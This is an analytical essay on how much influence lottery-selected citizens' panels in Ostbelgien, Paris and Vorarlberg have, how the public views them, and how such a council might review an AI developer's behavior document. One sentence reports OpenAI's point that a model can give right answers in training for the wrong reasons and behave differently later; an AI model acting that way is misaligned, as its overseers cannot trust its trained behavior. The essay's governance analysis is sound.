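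A change counted as minor if it kept the recommendation's aim but adjusted the means, for instance by giving the job to a different authority. It counted as major if it altered the aim, or if politicians took the recommendation only as inspiration for something else.

Uptake, the share of recommendations that an authority adopts, depends heavily on which responses count as adoption. Politicians fully supported 18% of the 45 recommendations. Including those they supported with minor changes raises the share to 33%, and including those with major changes raises it to 58%. A generous count would also include the six existing measures that the government promised to promote better, for a total of 71%.

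For the care panel alone, the same four steps give 14%, 36%, 64% and 93%. Mehr Demokratie's figure for that panel is half of the recommendations, between the second and third of these. All of these numbers are defensible, so an uptake figure means very little without a definition. Counting full support plus minor changes is probably fairest, because a recommendation with a new aim is no longer really the panel's.

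These are also all official positions, and a supported recommendation may never become a finished measure. Gebauer and colleagues chose the word "support" because it was too early to speak of implementation. They optimistically assume that politicians who endorse a recommendation become morally responsible for carrying it out.

Later figures suggest that some supported recommendations were not reflected in parliament's decisions. Mehr Demokratie, summarising an official report, counts 41 recommendations from the first four panels that parliament adopted whole or in modified form and that were reflected in its decisions. Seven concerned care and 20 concerned housing, which leaves 14 for inclusive education and digital participation together. Yet Gebauer and colleagues found 17 supported recommendations on inclusive education alone. Either at least three of those were not reflected in parliament's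 decisions, or the official report used a stricter standard.

The first three panels alone made 90 recommendations, so the 41 are less than 46% of what the four panels recommended. Housing did about as well as the rest, with 20 out of 45. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the fifth, sixth and seventh panels.

### Why politicians refused or changed recommendations

The one refusal on care concerned patients' access to their own files, which is outside the region's powers. Lack of powers also explains some of the changes. The care panel's first recommendation was for several training routes into nursing and care work, with easy transfers between them, because members thought Germany's training was more attractive to young people. The government and parliament replied that they couldn't act without consulting Belgium's Dutch- and French-speaking communities, and that the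 idea might lower the quality of training. They proposed instead to make further study easier for people who already had a care qualification.

Other changes were smaller. The panel wanted care homes to adopt a Swedish model called Tubbe, in which residents help make decisions. Politicians liked the idea but would apply it systematically only to future projects, so existing homes would not all have to reorganise.

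The nine refusals on inclusive education were less serious than they look in the table, because several concerned themed days or discussion forums, which politicians thought were purely symbolic or already covered by a broader recommendation. This panel had kept its absent colleagues' unfinished ideas. Rejecting a themed day is a minor defeat for the citizens, but the table counts it the same as rejecting a new training system.

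Politicians also had almost no part in either panel before the recommendations were final. The health minister answered questions at the care panel's first meeting, but the education minister, whose responsibilities included nurse training, did not attend. Gebauer and colleagues suggest involving the authorities earlier, so that members learn sooner what is feasible. The council has since decided to give members an information brochure at the start.

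Involving politicians earlier would almost certainly raise uptake, but it might not give citizens more influence. In Paris, joint drafting reduced 43 recommendations to 20 measures before the homelessness bill was final, so a count that starts with the final bill gives 100% uptake. If Ostbelgien's politicians had talked the care panel out of its training proposal in the second meeting, uptake would have been higher, but the citizens would have been no better off.

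### What the Paris booklets show

The City of Paris published two progress booklets in July 2025. One covers 38 measures from the first assembly (16 on children's reading, 10 on renovating homes and 12 on the street code). The other covers 25 from the second assembly (5 on garden streets and 20 on homelessness). The city council had already adopted all 63, so the remaining question is whether the city carried them out.

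The city marks each measure as done, in progress or not done, and adds a short description. The marks are the city's assessment of its own work, and the descriptions are more informative than the marks.

Some describe real results. The homelessness bill asked for a committee in every district to follow people living on the street. The city began setting these up in September 2024, and by the end of that year they had held 65 meetings and drawn up plans for more than 200 cases, according to Ville de Paris. They started only two months after the council vote, so the city had probably begun preparing them while the citizens were still drafting the bill. The bill also asked the city to study whether a new financial benefit would be worthwhile, and the city went further by using its fund for young people to create a grant of up to €500 for people on the street to buy essentials.

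The city scaled back or delayed other measures. The citizens wanted a study that would follow young people from age 17 to 25 as they left the care system. The city instead did a quick internal study of young adults who had left care a few months earlier, and called it a first step. A plan to bring speech therapists into schools is on hold until the city recruits one.

The city's answer on garden streets shows how a progress report can be accurate and still flattering. In a July 2024 motion, the assembly asked for 100 garden streets by the end of the council's term, with at least half of the surface permeable. The answer opens with more than 300 streets and squares greened since 2020, four years before the motion, so a reader who stops there will think the city delivered three times the target. It then gives seven examples that the city considers garden streets and names eight more due before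 the term ended in 2026. The city also softened the 50% minimum to a figure to "tend towards", for practical reasons such as underground pipes and access for fire engines.

The street code raises a different problem, because the city lists actions it had other reasons to take. Under the recommendation to adapt parking to new forms of transport, it lists the removal of 5,000 rental scooters, but it ended the rental contracts because of a citywide vote in April 2023. It also lists the removal of parking spaces near pedestrian crossings, which national law requires by the end of 2026. On enforcement, it reports 1,178,353 fines in 2024 but gives no figure for an earlier year, so the booklet doesn't show whether enforcement increased.

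### Vorarlberg's climate panel

Booklets like these don't separate what citizens changed from what would have happened anyway. Kubanda tried to do so for Vorarlberg's 2021 climate panel, which 20 residents joined after a petition gathered 1,278 signatures. The method, from the political scientists Julien Vrydagh and Didier Caluwaerts, compares what a government wanted before a panel, what the panel recommended, and what the government decided afterwards.

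Kubanda took the government's initial position from the environmental part of its programme for 2019–2024. The only source for its final position was its written reply to the panel, so the study measures stated positions rather than policy. If the programme promises more charging stations for electric cars, the panel asks for the same thing, and the government agrees, an ordinary count would record a success, but this method would record no change in the government's position.

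Of the panel's 31 recommendations, 17 matched what the government already wanted. Ten had no effect, because the government disagreed, thought it had already dealt with the matter, or didn't address the recommendation. For example, when the panel asked for affordable public transport, the government answered that its annual passes were already cheap.

Only four recommendations changed the government's stated position at all. The government welcomed an index to track the state's progress on climate targets. It said it would look at new ways for residents to influence climate policy and at making nursery teachers more aware of environmental topics. It declined to strengthen the position of the state's environmental experts, as the panel had recommended, but saw room to improve permit procedures. Kubanda found no firm commitment in any of the four replies, and the most the government offered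 was to look into the matter.

By an ordinary count, the panel would get credit for 21 of its 31 recommendations, or 68%. Excluding what the government already wanted leaves 13%. The Brussels regional parliament reports a figure close to the first, with 69% of its mixed committees' recommendations being implemented. That figure may be accurate, but without a record of what the legislators wanted beforehand, we can't tell whether the committees had a great deal of influence or very little.

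Kubanda's numbers are rough because one person coded the material once, and many of the government's replies discussed the environment in general without addressing a particular recommendation. The panel also had little to add, because the Greens were in the governing coalition and Vorarlberg had in 2019 become the first Austrian state to declare a climate emergency. Climate assemblies elsewhere have asked for more than their governments were doing. *Assessing the substantive outputs of deliberative minipublics* (2025) summarises a study of eleven of them by Lage and colleagues, which found that they proposed regulation more often than official policies did.

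The method can also understate a panel's influence. A government that hears 20 ordinary residents endorse its climate plans may find it easier to defend them against opponents or to protect their budget. This effect would appear in the results as no change.

### Cherry-picking and the problem of cause

Ostbelgien's results look a lot like cherry-picking, in which a government adopts the recommendations that fit its existing plans and sets the others aside. Gebauer and colleagues link at least six of the eight fully supported recommendations to reforms that were under way or planned. Two of them, for example, would add inclusive teaching to the training of teachers and school heads, which matched school reforms already in progress. Three others were for better public information about inclusion, which the government had not explicitly planned but which fitted its wider reform of public communication.

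The same pattern would appear if politicians were sincere. A panel that hears the same good experts as a ministry will often reach the same conclusions, and a ministry should carry out a reform it believes in whether or not citizens ask for it. Gebauer and colleagues say they can't tell from their observations whether the authorities were cherry-picking. To find out, they would need to know what politicians would have done without the panel, which the politicians themselves may not know.

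A before-and-after comparison only partly solves this, because other events between the two dates can also affect the outcome. When Vorarlberg's government acknowledged that its permit procedures could improve, it cited a study that had found shortcomings. Kubanda still counts this as limited influence by the panel, but the study alone may have led to the acknowledgement. Ostbelgien's smartphone ban is even harder to attribute, because a panel, a party and the neighbouring school system all wanted one.

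*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) examines why Spanish local authorities accept some citizens' proposals and reject or alter others. The project followed 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 municipalities (Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith). The features of a proposal best explained what happened to it. Proposals did better if they were cheap, had outside funding, had the support of local officials, and didn't challenge the way the administration already worked. The number of proposals a process produced made no difference.

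Those results fit the cases here well, although not all the processes used lottery-selected panels, and Spanish town halls differ from regional parliaments. Vorarlberg's government was most enthusiastic about a climate index, which costs little and is uncontroversial. Ostbelgien's politicians rejected the care panel's plan for new training routes, which would have required a new system and the agreement of two other governments.

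An easy success isn't always a sign of bad faith, since ideas that are popular and easy to adopt are often good. But a panel can get more of its recommendations adopted by asking for less. *Assessing the substantive outputs of deliberative minipublics* describes a classification by Poole and Elstub that would show when this happens. It records how far each recommendation would change existing policy and how easily anyone could tell whether the authority had met it. Six adopted recommendations that each required a large change would then look better than 20 that asked the city to continue what it was doing.

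### Does having to give reasons change the decision?

The duty to explain seems mostly to document decisions that politicians would have made anyway. Ostbelgien's ministers had no power over patient files, and having to explain this didn't change it. In Mehr Demokratie's account, the council's secretary, Anna Stuers, praises the explanations as transparent and detailed and says that they help citizens understand politics. She has an interest in the scheme's success, but the claim is modest and probably true. She doesn't say that the need to explain changed a minister's mind.

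The wording of Ostbelgien's duty limits it further. Parliament must give reasons only for recommendations it won't follow, so nobody has to say whether an accepted one was already in the government's plans, which is what an outsider would most want to know. Ministers who don't want to defend a refusal also have an incentive to praise the idea behind a recommendation and then do something else. Eleven of the 45 recommendations received this kind of partial support, though there is no evidence that anyone did this deliberately.

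There are some signs that having to reply had a small effect. In six cases the authorities answered that a measure already existed, but admitted that residents couldn't easily find or understand it and promised to publicise it better. They probably wouldn't have volunteered that admission if they hadn't had to reply.

The public sessions also let citizens contest the reasons. Gebauer and colleagues report that at the final session on care, a former panel member who wanted the German style of training accused politicians of "sheer unwillingness", arguing that other European countries manage it. Having to face the citizens had a clearer effect on how politicians treated them than on what politicians decided. Politicians started inviting the council to committee meetings more often, but they didn't give way on training.

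This evidence is limited because no government has run similar panels with and without a duty to give reasons. An authority could make the duty more useful, with little extra work, by publishing its existing plans on a subject before a panel meets. Members would then be less likely to ask for things that already exist, and anyone could later check which of the accepted recommendations were new.

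## Do people outside these bodies know about them and accept their results?

In April 2020, seven months after the council began meeting, only half of Ostbelgien's residents knew that the citizens' dialogue existed, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung. The foundation doesn't say who did the research, how many people they asked or how they worded the question, so the figure is rough.

For half to have heard of the council is respectable for a new advisory body in the first weeks of a pandemic. But the region is small, and its politicians and residents meet all the time, so it is easier to hear about a citizens' council there than in most places.

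Most residents who knew about the council must have heard some way other than word of mouth, though, probably from reports of the launch or from invitation letters. Fewer than 100 people had served on the council, the first panel or the childcare trial. If each of them had told 100 different people, the news would have reached about one resident in eight. In a big city, word of mouth reaches an even smaller share of residents. If the 300 members of the first three Paris assemblies each told 100 people, they would reach less than 1.5% of the population.

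Küpper (2021), in *Le dialogue citoyen permanent et les élites régionales en Communauté germanophone*, a master's thesis on how the region's elites saw the dialogue, notes that the launch received wide coverage in the national and foreign press but drew very little local reaction. The foreign interest then faded. Junius found that journalists had written about the model's design and paid little or no attention to what the panels discussed or recommended. A council member told him that acquaintances had seldom heard of the dialogue, and conceded that a citizens' assembly is hard to present attractively.

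In the dialogue's fifth year, the broadcaster BRF reported that the dialogue still seemed little known. Just over three dozen people came to a public information event that the organisers held in the village of Hünningen. Thomas Förster, then the council's chair, said he had expected a low turnout and had wanted to make a start with a first event. The five-year review by Velghe and colleagues, who had followed the dialogue since its foundation, gives no figure for public awareness, so it is unclear whether the share of people who know about the dialogue is now above or below half.

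### What does "knowing about" a council mean?

Two surveys in Ireland show how much measured awareness depends on the question asked. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) reports that 20% of its Irish respondents said in 2022 that they knew about minipublics, the academic term for panels chosen by lottery. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (Germann, 2025) reports that 88% of its Irish respondents, surveyed late the same year, said they had heard of the concept.

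Irish awareness can't have quadrupled within months. Having heard of something requires much less than knowing about it, and the two samples may also have differed. The 50% in Ostbelgien could be people who were well informed or people who vaguely recognised a name.

Awareness is also different from approval, and neither guarantees that people will accept a decision they dislike. A mother in Eupen might approve of choosing citizens by lottery without knowing that her own parliament does it. She might also know about the council and approve of it until a panel recommends banning her son's phone at school. People often treat evidence of one attitude as evidence of another, especially when supporters cite a favorable poll as proof that the public will accept a panel's results.

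### Do people like the idea?

Whether people accept these bodies depends mostly on how much power the citizens would have. El Herfi and colleagues report that polls in Luxembourg show a majority in favour of using citizens' assemblies more often. In March 2020, researchers asked 15,406 adults in 15 western European countries whether it was a good idea to let randomly selected citizens make decisions instead of politicians. Support averaged 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, with about 18% of people answering zero and 6% answering ten. The researchers chose this strong wording because they feared that people would approve of an advisory body simply for seeming harmless.

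People with the lowest opinion of political elites rated the idea about 2.7 points higher than those with the best opinion, after accounting for other differences. People who felt less competent in politics and people with less education also liked it more. Volunteers have almost the opposite profile, and the residents who most want someone other than politicians to decide often ignore the invitation.

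Some of the support was also self-interested. The researchers told half of the respondents what share of their compatriots agreed with them on European integration, social benefits and immigration. People who learned that they were in the majority became keener on letting a citizens' assembly decide the issue. Moving from the least to the most widely shared position raised support by about 0.35 points on immigration and 1.4 points on social benefits, although people who weren't given the figures showed a similar tendency on benefits. People who support assemblies for this reason may stop doing so after the first result they dislike.

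Goldberg and colleagues ran the same conjoint experiment in the United States, Ireland and Finland. People rated hypothetical citizens' panels whose features varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each feature mattered. The results were almost identical in all three countries, although the countries differ a good deal in how much people trust politicians and how often governments have used such panels. People found the panels moderately attractive. They preferred large panels and recommendations backed by clear majorities, and they were very reluctant to let panels make binding decisions or operate independently of existing institutions.

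*Catching the deliberative wave* (Goldberg and Bächtiger, 2022) had already found that people in Germany were reluctant to give such panels strong powers. It used a representative sample of people who had never served on one. The pattern is therefore fairly robust, at least in rich democracies.

Respondents who had served on a panel were less opposed to giving panels power than other respondents, as were those who distrusted politicians but trusted other citizens to make decisions. Both groups still opposed it. Serving on a panel may not have caused the difference among former members, since they were not randomly assigned to panels and may have liked the idea before they joined. They also made up less than 5% of the respondents.

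### Accepting a decision one dislikes

Germann's experiment comes closest to testing acceptance. He asked 1,308 Irish residents whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, paid for by higher taxes and by replacing most other benefits. Each then read one of six fictional accounts of how the country had settled the question. In every account, parliament made the final decision and decided against what the respondent wanted.

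Some respondents read that parliament decided alone. Others read that it first consulted a panel that closely mirrored the adult population, and that the panel recommended the outcome they opposed. Those who read about the panel rated both the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision higher, each by about 60% of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in this group was more accepting than about 73% of those who read that parliament decided alone. That is a large effect for a few sentences about procedure, especially since the panel had disagreed with the respondent.

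The other four versions described panels that did not mirror the population. Some had too many university graduates, and others had too many people who initially disagreed with the respondent about basic income. An excess of five percentage points cut the gain roughly in half, and an excess of 20 points could eliminate it.

Real panels can easily be off by five points, which is one or two people on a panel of 30. Quotas on education prevent much larger errors, but quotas rarely cover opinions. If the public is evenly split on a question, a purely random group of 30 will be off by at least two people nearly six times in ten.

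Germann told his respondents the exact size of each imbalance, but residents seldom learn such numbers outside an experiment. Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016–2018 had too many middle- and upper-class members, but he notes that the Irish media hardly discussed it. An unbalanced panel may therefore keep its public support until an opponent points out the imbalance, as Madrid's deputy mayor did when she argued for abolishing the Observatory.

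The gain also depends on whether politicians follow the panel's advice. Germann cites an earlier experiment he ran with Sofie Marien and Lala Muradova, in which the gain could disappear when the authorities did not follow the advice. In another, by van Dijk and Lefevere in Belgium, ignoring the advice could even leave a government worse off than if it had never consulted a panel. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that questions about following or ignoring a panel prompt a "knee-jerk" preference for following it. That is a fair worry, though it seems natural for people to resent a consultation that the government then ignores.

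These experiments tested a single recommendation that the authorities either followed or didn't. In Ostbelgien, some of the panels' recommendations are supported, some changed and some refused, and it is hard to guess how residents would judge that.

Every respondent in Germann's experiment knew about the panel because they had just read about it. If only half of a population knew, and they reacted as his respondents did, the average gain would fall from 60% to 30% of a standard deviation. If one resident in ten had heard about a particular recommendation, the gain would be 6%. Where few people follow the panels, a government's choice to consult or ignore them probably makes little difference to public acceptance.

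### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks people should not defer to these panels even if they are willing to. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), she argues against giving lottery-selected bodies the power to decide.

Suppose that 60% of the public supports a new road, as do 18 members of a well-balanced panel of 30. After five days of evidence, only ten members still support the road, and the panel rejects it. A resident who wants the road hears that people like her considered it and turned it down, but the panel's views no longer match the public's. She hasn't heard the evidence that changed eight members' minds, so she can't tell whether it would have changed hers. She also doesn't know whether the majority shares her interests and values. If the panel's decision were binding, she would have to obey it on trust, and she couldn't vote the members out.

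If deliberation changes nobody's mind, an opinion poll would give the same result as a binding panel for less money. But when deliberation does change minds, supporters can no longer claim that the panel expresses what the public thinks. Oregon's panel on Measure 73, for example, overwhelmingly opposed a proposal that most voters supported.

Lafont's objection is much stronger against proposals to replace parliaments with lottery-selected chambers than against the panels in Ostbelgien and Paris. Those panels only advise, and residents can vote against the politicians who follow their advice. Lafont herself accepts panels that advise and encourage wider public debate.

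Making a panel advisory doesn't completely remove the problem, because politicians can still use its advice to close a debate. Critics accused the Brussels Greens of something like this when a mixed committee took up the 5G network. A minister who says "the citizens have decided" is asking for the same deference that Lafont rejects, even if the law doesn't require it. Politicians can also ignore an advisory panel, but they may then lose the extra acceptance that made consulting it attractive.

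Supporters can also answer that a panel should publish its reasons, so that the resident who wants the road can weigh them herself. Some evidence suggests this helps. In a recent Finnish experiment based on a real climate jury, people who read the jury's recommendations and the reasons for them trusted the jury more, while details of how it had worked made no difference. But residents have to come across the reasons first. The response of Ostbelgien's parliament and government to the care panel in December 2020 ran to about 30 pages, which few people with a job and a family will read. Oregon's single page for voters is a much better attempt to meet Lafont's demand, although many voters never hear of it.

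The most ambitious reply is that deference can be reasonable, because nobody can study every public question and people already rely on parties, newspapers and friends. Goldberg's dissertation, *Where the grass is always greener* (2022), argues that citizens' panels can be useful shortcuts of this kind for some people. A panel of residents with no campaign donors and no career to protect may well deserve more trust than a party leaflet. Germann's respondents seem to have reasoned this way, since they gave weight to a panel that disagreed with them.

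Germann's respondents gave a citizens' panel much less weight when its members had not started out like the public, so their trust depended on a resemblance that most people can't check. Goldberg, in *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative*, used an experiment with students to study how people outside the panels view the legitimacy that Lafont questions. These experiments can refute a prediction that the public will reject the panels, but they can't settle whether deference is justified, which is a moral question. Lafont could accept all of Germann's results and keep her objection, because people can be willing to obey a body that has no right to command them. Survey answers are also easily changed when respondents first heard of a citizens' panel a minute earlier.

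### Does permanence make a council better known?

Niessen and Reuchamps argue that one-off panels are unlikely to cure public disaffection because they involve too few people on too few issues. A permanent council keeps adding people, but slowly. At 30 new panel members a year, Ostbelgien would have about 600 former members after two decades, less than 1% of its population. It would also send about 30,000 invitations in that time, enough to reach nearly two-fifths of the population if nobody got more than one. The invitations may therefore do more than the panels to make the council known.

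Permanence could also make a council less newsworthy, since even the first one in the world is routine by its eighth panel. Junius cites the philosopher Stefan Rummens's argument that people follow politics partly because it is a spectacle with familiar faces. Ostbelgien's council has no familiar faces for journalists to write about, because its members and chairs change so often.

The decline in coverage after 2019 fits this explanation, but it isn't strong evidence that permanence was responsible, because researchers have found that one-off panels get little coverage too. Response rates don't show growing interest. Bertelsmann Stiftung put the usual rate at just over 9% in March 2022, compared with nearly 12% for the first council. But the figures come from different kinds of invitation, and people who know about the council may still not want to give up five Saturdays.

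Ireland's experience suggests that an assembly's subject matters more than its permanence. Ireland has no permanent council, but its assemblies have dealt with some of its most divisive questions, and the one on abortion led to a national referendum in 2018. Ostbelgien's panels have discussed care, housing and school life, and none of their recommendations has gone to a public vote. Across the 15 countries in the 2020 survey, the number of assemblies a country had held had almost no correlation (0.03) with how much its people liked the idea. Holding more assemblies evidently isn't enough to win people over, though the survey can't show whether people were unaware of the assemblies or knew of them and were unmoved.

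El Herfi and colleagues advise Luxembourg, if it creates a permanent body, to plan publicity with the media and civic groups at every stage. Ostbelgien could test whether that works by repeating the 2020 question every few years and asking residents to name something a panel has recommended.

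## Which design features could carry over to a body on AI behavior?

Since 2022, AI companies have several times asked the public how their models should behave, but no permanent, lottery-selected body appears to review a major developer's behavior document. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme, recounts most of this history in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

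| Year | Organiser | People | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Meta | Nearly 6,500 in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality |
| 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a model's constitution |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants | Prototypes for collecting public input |
| 2023 and 2024 | Meta | More than 1,000 each time | Generative AI, including chatbots |
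| 2025 | OpenAI | More than 1,000 in 19 countries | Responses to prompts related to the Model Spec |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope for |

Anthropic's 2023 experiment went furthest, because the company trained a model on the result. The public's suggestions became 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). The model trained on them performed as well as the original and was less biased. But Anthropic had no obligation to repeat the exercise. It replaced its constitution in January 2026, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) credits staff, several Claude models and external reviewers. Landemore complains that the people who talk to Claude had no part in it.

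OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the most recent exercise that fed directly into a behavior document, the company's Model Spec. Participants each ranked four possible responses to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

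Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with the help of AI models, and sent them through internal review. OpenAI adopted some of them, but not the proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular people. It concedes that it never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

Public bodies have also held assemblies on AI. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists a civic assembly in Snohomish and a series of panels in Utah, but these feed into public policy and have no role in a company's document. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly also exists, though Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* describes one on AI as still to be designed. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance.

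### Proposals for a standing body

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) gives the most detailed plan for a lottery-selected council in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. The "People's AI Constitution Council" would consist of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public with 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, would analyse the submissions and test models trained on the chosen constitutions. The US government would then buy only models that follow one of the three, so companies could refuse but would lose federal contracts.

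*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes a national AI model with a public mandate, using Denmark as an example. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide. Landemore asks Meta to turn its forums into a "standing global institution" but says little about how it would work from year to year.

So far these are designs on paper, although Beltoft and colleagues did simulate theirs.

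### Choosing the questions and rotating the members

In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI chose the prompts, and it acknowledges that this shaped the feedback. A separate agenda council would choose the questions instead, and the developer would have to consider them. To help the council choose well, the developer would also have to tell it what users complain about, where the model often fails, and which clauses the developer's own staff dispute. Companies will probably resist sharing their failures, which are embarrassing and sometimes useful to attackers, but a regulator could require them to do so with the council in confidence.

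None of these proposals copies Ostbelgien's split between a council that picks the question and a panel that answers it. In Frazier's proposal, outsiders write the constitutions and the council selects among them. This keeps members from growing attached to their own text, but they have to choose whole documents. A member who likes one constitution on politics and another on medical advice has to give up one of them, at least until a later council amends the winner. In Beltoft and colleagues' design, anyone can challenge a provision, but one committee decides both whether the challenge is justified and what the text will say.

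*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that assemblies are good at stating values in advance and at judging afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialised knowledge. A clause on political questions would therefore belong on an assembly's agenda, but a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards would not.

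Frazier's 100 members would apparently start and finish together, so each council would inherit three constitutions from people who had all left. If 25 members changed every six months instead, 75 would always have at least six months' experience. This would require a permanent secretariat, and each intake would need a three-month briefing and new confidentiality agreements. None of the AI proposals described here includes staggered terms. Beltoft and colleagues drew their simulated committee once and kept it for the whole run, so their results can't show how turnover would affect it.

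### Replying and drafting together

OpenAI came close to giving a reasoned reply when it published which changes it had adopted and which it had not. But the participants had made no recommendations. OpenAI inferred what they wanted from their rankings, so nobody was in a position to object that its reply missed the point.

A proper duty to reply would start from text that the citizens wrote. The developer would set a deadline and name someone with the authority to answer. It would give a reason for each decision and say whether it had already planned to do what each accepted recommendation asks. Ostbelgien doesn't require disclosure of earlier plans. If some reasons involve security or trade secrets, the company could explain them to the council privately and publish a short summary. A company that promised voluntarily to reply could stop, so a regulator could make the reply compulsory.

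Beltoft and colleagues would go further and record the losing side in the document itself. They would label each provision "settled", "contested" or "underdetermined". A contested provision would carry a minority version with the same standing as the main one, and the committee would return to it at each scheduled review. "Underdetermined" would mark matters the document deliberately leaves open, such as conflicts between different countries' laws. The idea is attractive for political clauses because a later panel wouldn't have to rediscover the objection. The developer would still have to decide how the model answers users. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that it could present several views, follow the main version by default, or refer the matter to a human.

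They also propose a committee divided between citizens and developers, the closest equivalent to joint drafting in Paris. Their simulation had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. Some of the citizens were bad actors who proposed harmful provisions. A run counted as a success if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless, and at least 95% of runs succeeded as long as bad actors made up no more than 55% of the citizens. When at least three-quarters of the citizens were bad actors using a mix of tactics, a committee with 25% developers failed completely, while one with 75% developers adopted almost nothing harmful.

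The simulation assumes that every developer is honest, but people usually want a council because they doubt that a company's interests match the public's. This result is therefore a weak argument for giving developers more seats. The simulation's finding about workload is more useful. Even with no bad actors, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, because new proposals alone took up all of the committee's capacity. A real council would need strict limits on how many clauses it took on.

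Joint drafting would require a developer to send people who understand training, for several days, and let them speak frankly, but it could prevent a lot of wasted work. OpenAI's internal review considered questions that participants couldn't see, such as whether a permissive rule might enable mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. Citizens who heard these concerns while drafting could adjust a recommendation or insist on it anyway. Joint drafting may also change how the company's staff work. Chwalisz, in an essay for a Canadian series on democratic legitimacy and AI, reports that some Paris departments doubted that residents could improve on their work, but that the quality of the results began to influence how departments worked. The citizens should still publish their own list first, so that outsiders can see what the company talked them out of.

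### A review date and a public record

Oregon's panels come closest to reviewing a rule before it takes effect, because they report before the vote. An AI developer could publish a draft clause and wait, for example, 30 days before adopting it, so that the council could object before the company trained a model on it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company usually aims to describe behavior zero to three months ahead of the present. A 30-day wait would fit some changes but delay those that describe what a model is about to do.

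Frazier's constitutions would stay in force for two years, and CAISI could reconvene the council sooner if new AI abilities made a constitution inadequate, so the council would be reviewing rules already in use. Landemore asks Anthropic to open its next revision to the public, which is closer to an advance review, but she doesn't set a waiting period. A regulator could make a waiting period a condition of government contracts.

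Any waiting period needs an exception for emergencies. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* suggests that an assembly set the limits of emergency action beforehand. For instance, a council might let the company change a clause overnight to stop serious harm, as long as the company explains the change within two weeks.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that frontier AI companies publish a governance map and a decision register. A council could use the same kind of public register to link each recommendation to the developer's reply, the new wording, the first model trained on that wording, and the test results. OpenAI already publishes its Model Spec and a set of tests, so some of this material is already public.

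The flattering progress booklets in Paris suggest that the company shouldn't be the only one to record the results. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues similarly that if AI companies hire the safety evaluators and also define the thresholds, the findings won't reassure a rival. They probably won't reassure a sceptical public either.

An industry body may not be independent enough to keep the register. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that the companies fund it and no public agency oversees it. The US financial body they modelled it on does answer to a federal regulator.

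### What "implemented" means for a model

A developer could say it had implemented a recommendation after changing only one of three things: the text of its behavior document, the way it trains the model, or what the model measurably does.

Changes to the text are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare two published versions, but they may also be the least significant. OpenAI counts some of its changes as clarifications, which reword a principle without altering it, and it acknowledges that training can lag behind its Model Spec.

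Changes to training are much harder to see from outside. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. A company could add a thousand examples on political questions without touching the published text, or rewrite the text and add no examples. Only staff or an outside examiner with deep access could tell whether the training had changed. More training doesn't guarantee the intended result. According to OpenAI, a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

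Measured behavior matters most to users, but the score depends on the test. OpenAI designed its published test suite to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. That is sensible for an overview but not nearly enough to judge one disputed clause. A score can also rise because a revision brought the Spec closer to the model's existing behavior. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported better adherence in early 2025 but noted that policy changes might explain some of the improvement. To separate changes in the model from changes in the text, a council would need to test the old and new models against the same wording.

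An AI product can also behave differently from its underlying model, because a developer can quickly add or remove hidden instructions and filters without retraining the model. A council should therefore test the service people use, and ask whether the model, the instructions or the filters caused any change in its behavior.

A council's recommendation should probably count as "implemented" when the AI's behavior has changed in the intended direction, by more than chance would explain, on a test the council agreed to in advance. Changes to the AI's written guidelines or training are better treated as steps toward implementation.

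### A hypothetical council at work

The following example, including its dates and numbers, is hypothetical. An AI developer agrees to work with a permanent council of 24 residents of one country, who serve staggered 18-month terms. An independent secretariat runs the lotteries and keeps the register.

In January 2027 the council reads 40 public suggestions and the developer's list of common complaints. It picks the clause on contested political questions, which requires the model to be balanced and not share its opinions. Some critics say the model uses balance to avoid taking a position when the facts are clear, and others say it slips opinions in. The council words the question as "How should the model respond when people ask about issues on which voters disagree?"

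A separate panel of 60, chosen by a lottery that also balances party preference, meets for five days in March and April. Members question the developer's staff and outside critics, and read answers from the current model. They publish a first list of nine recommendations. In May, they spend two days with four people who train the model, and reduce the list to four recommendations. The register gives a reason for each recommendation they merged or dropped.

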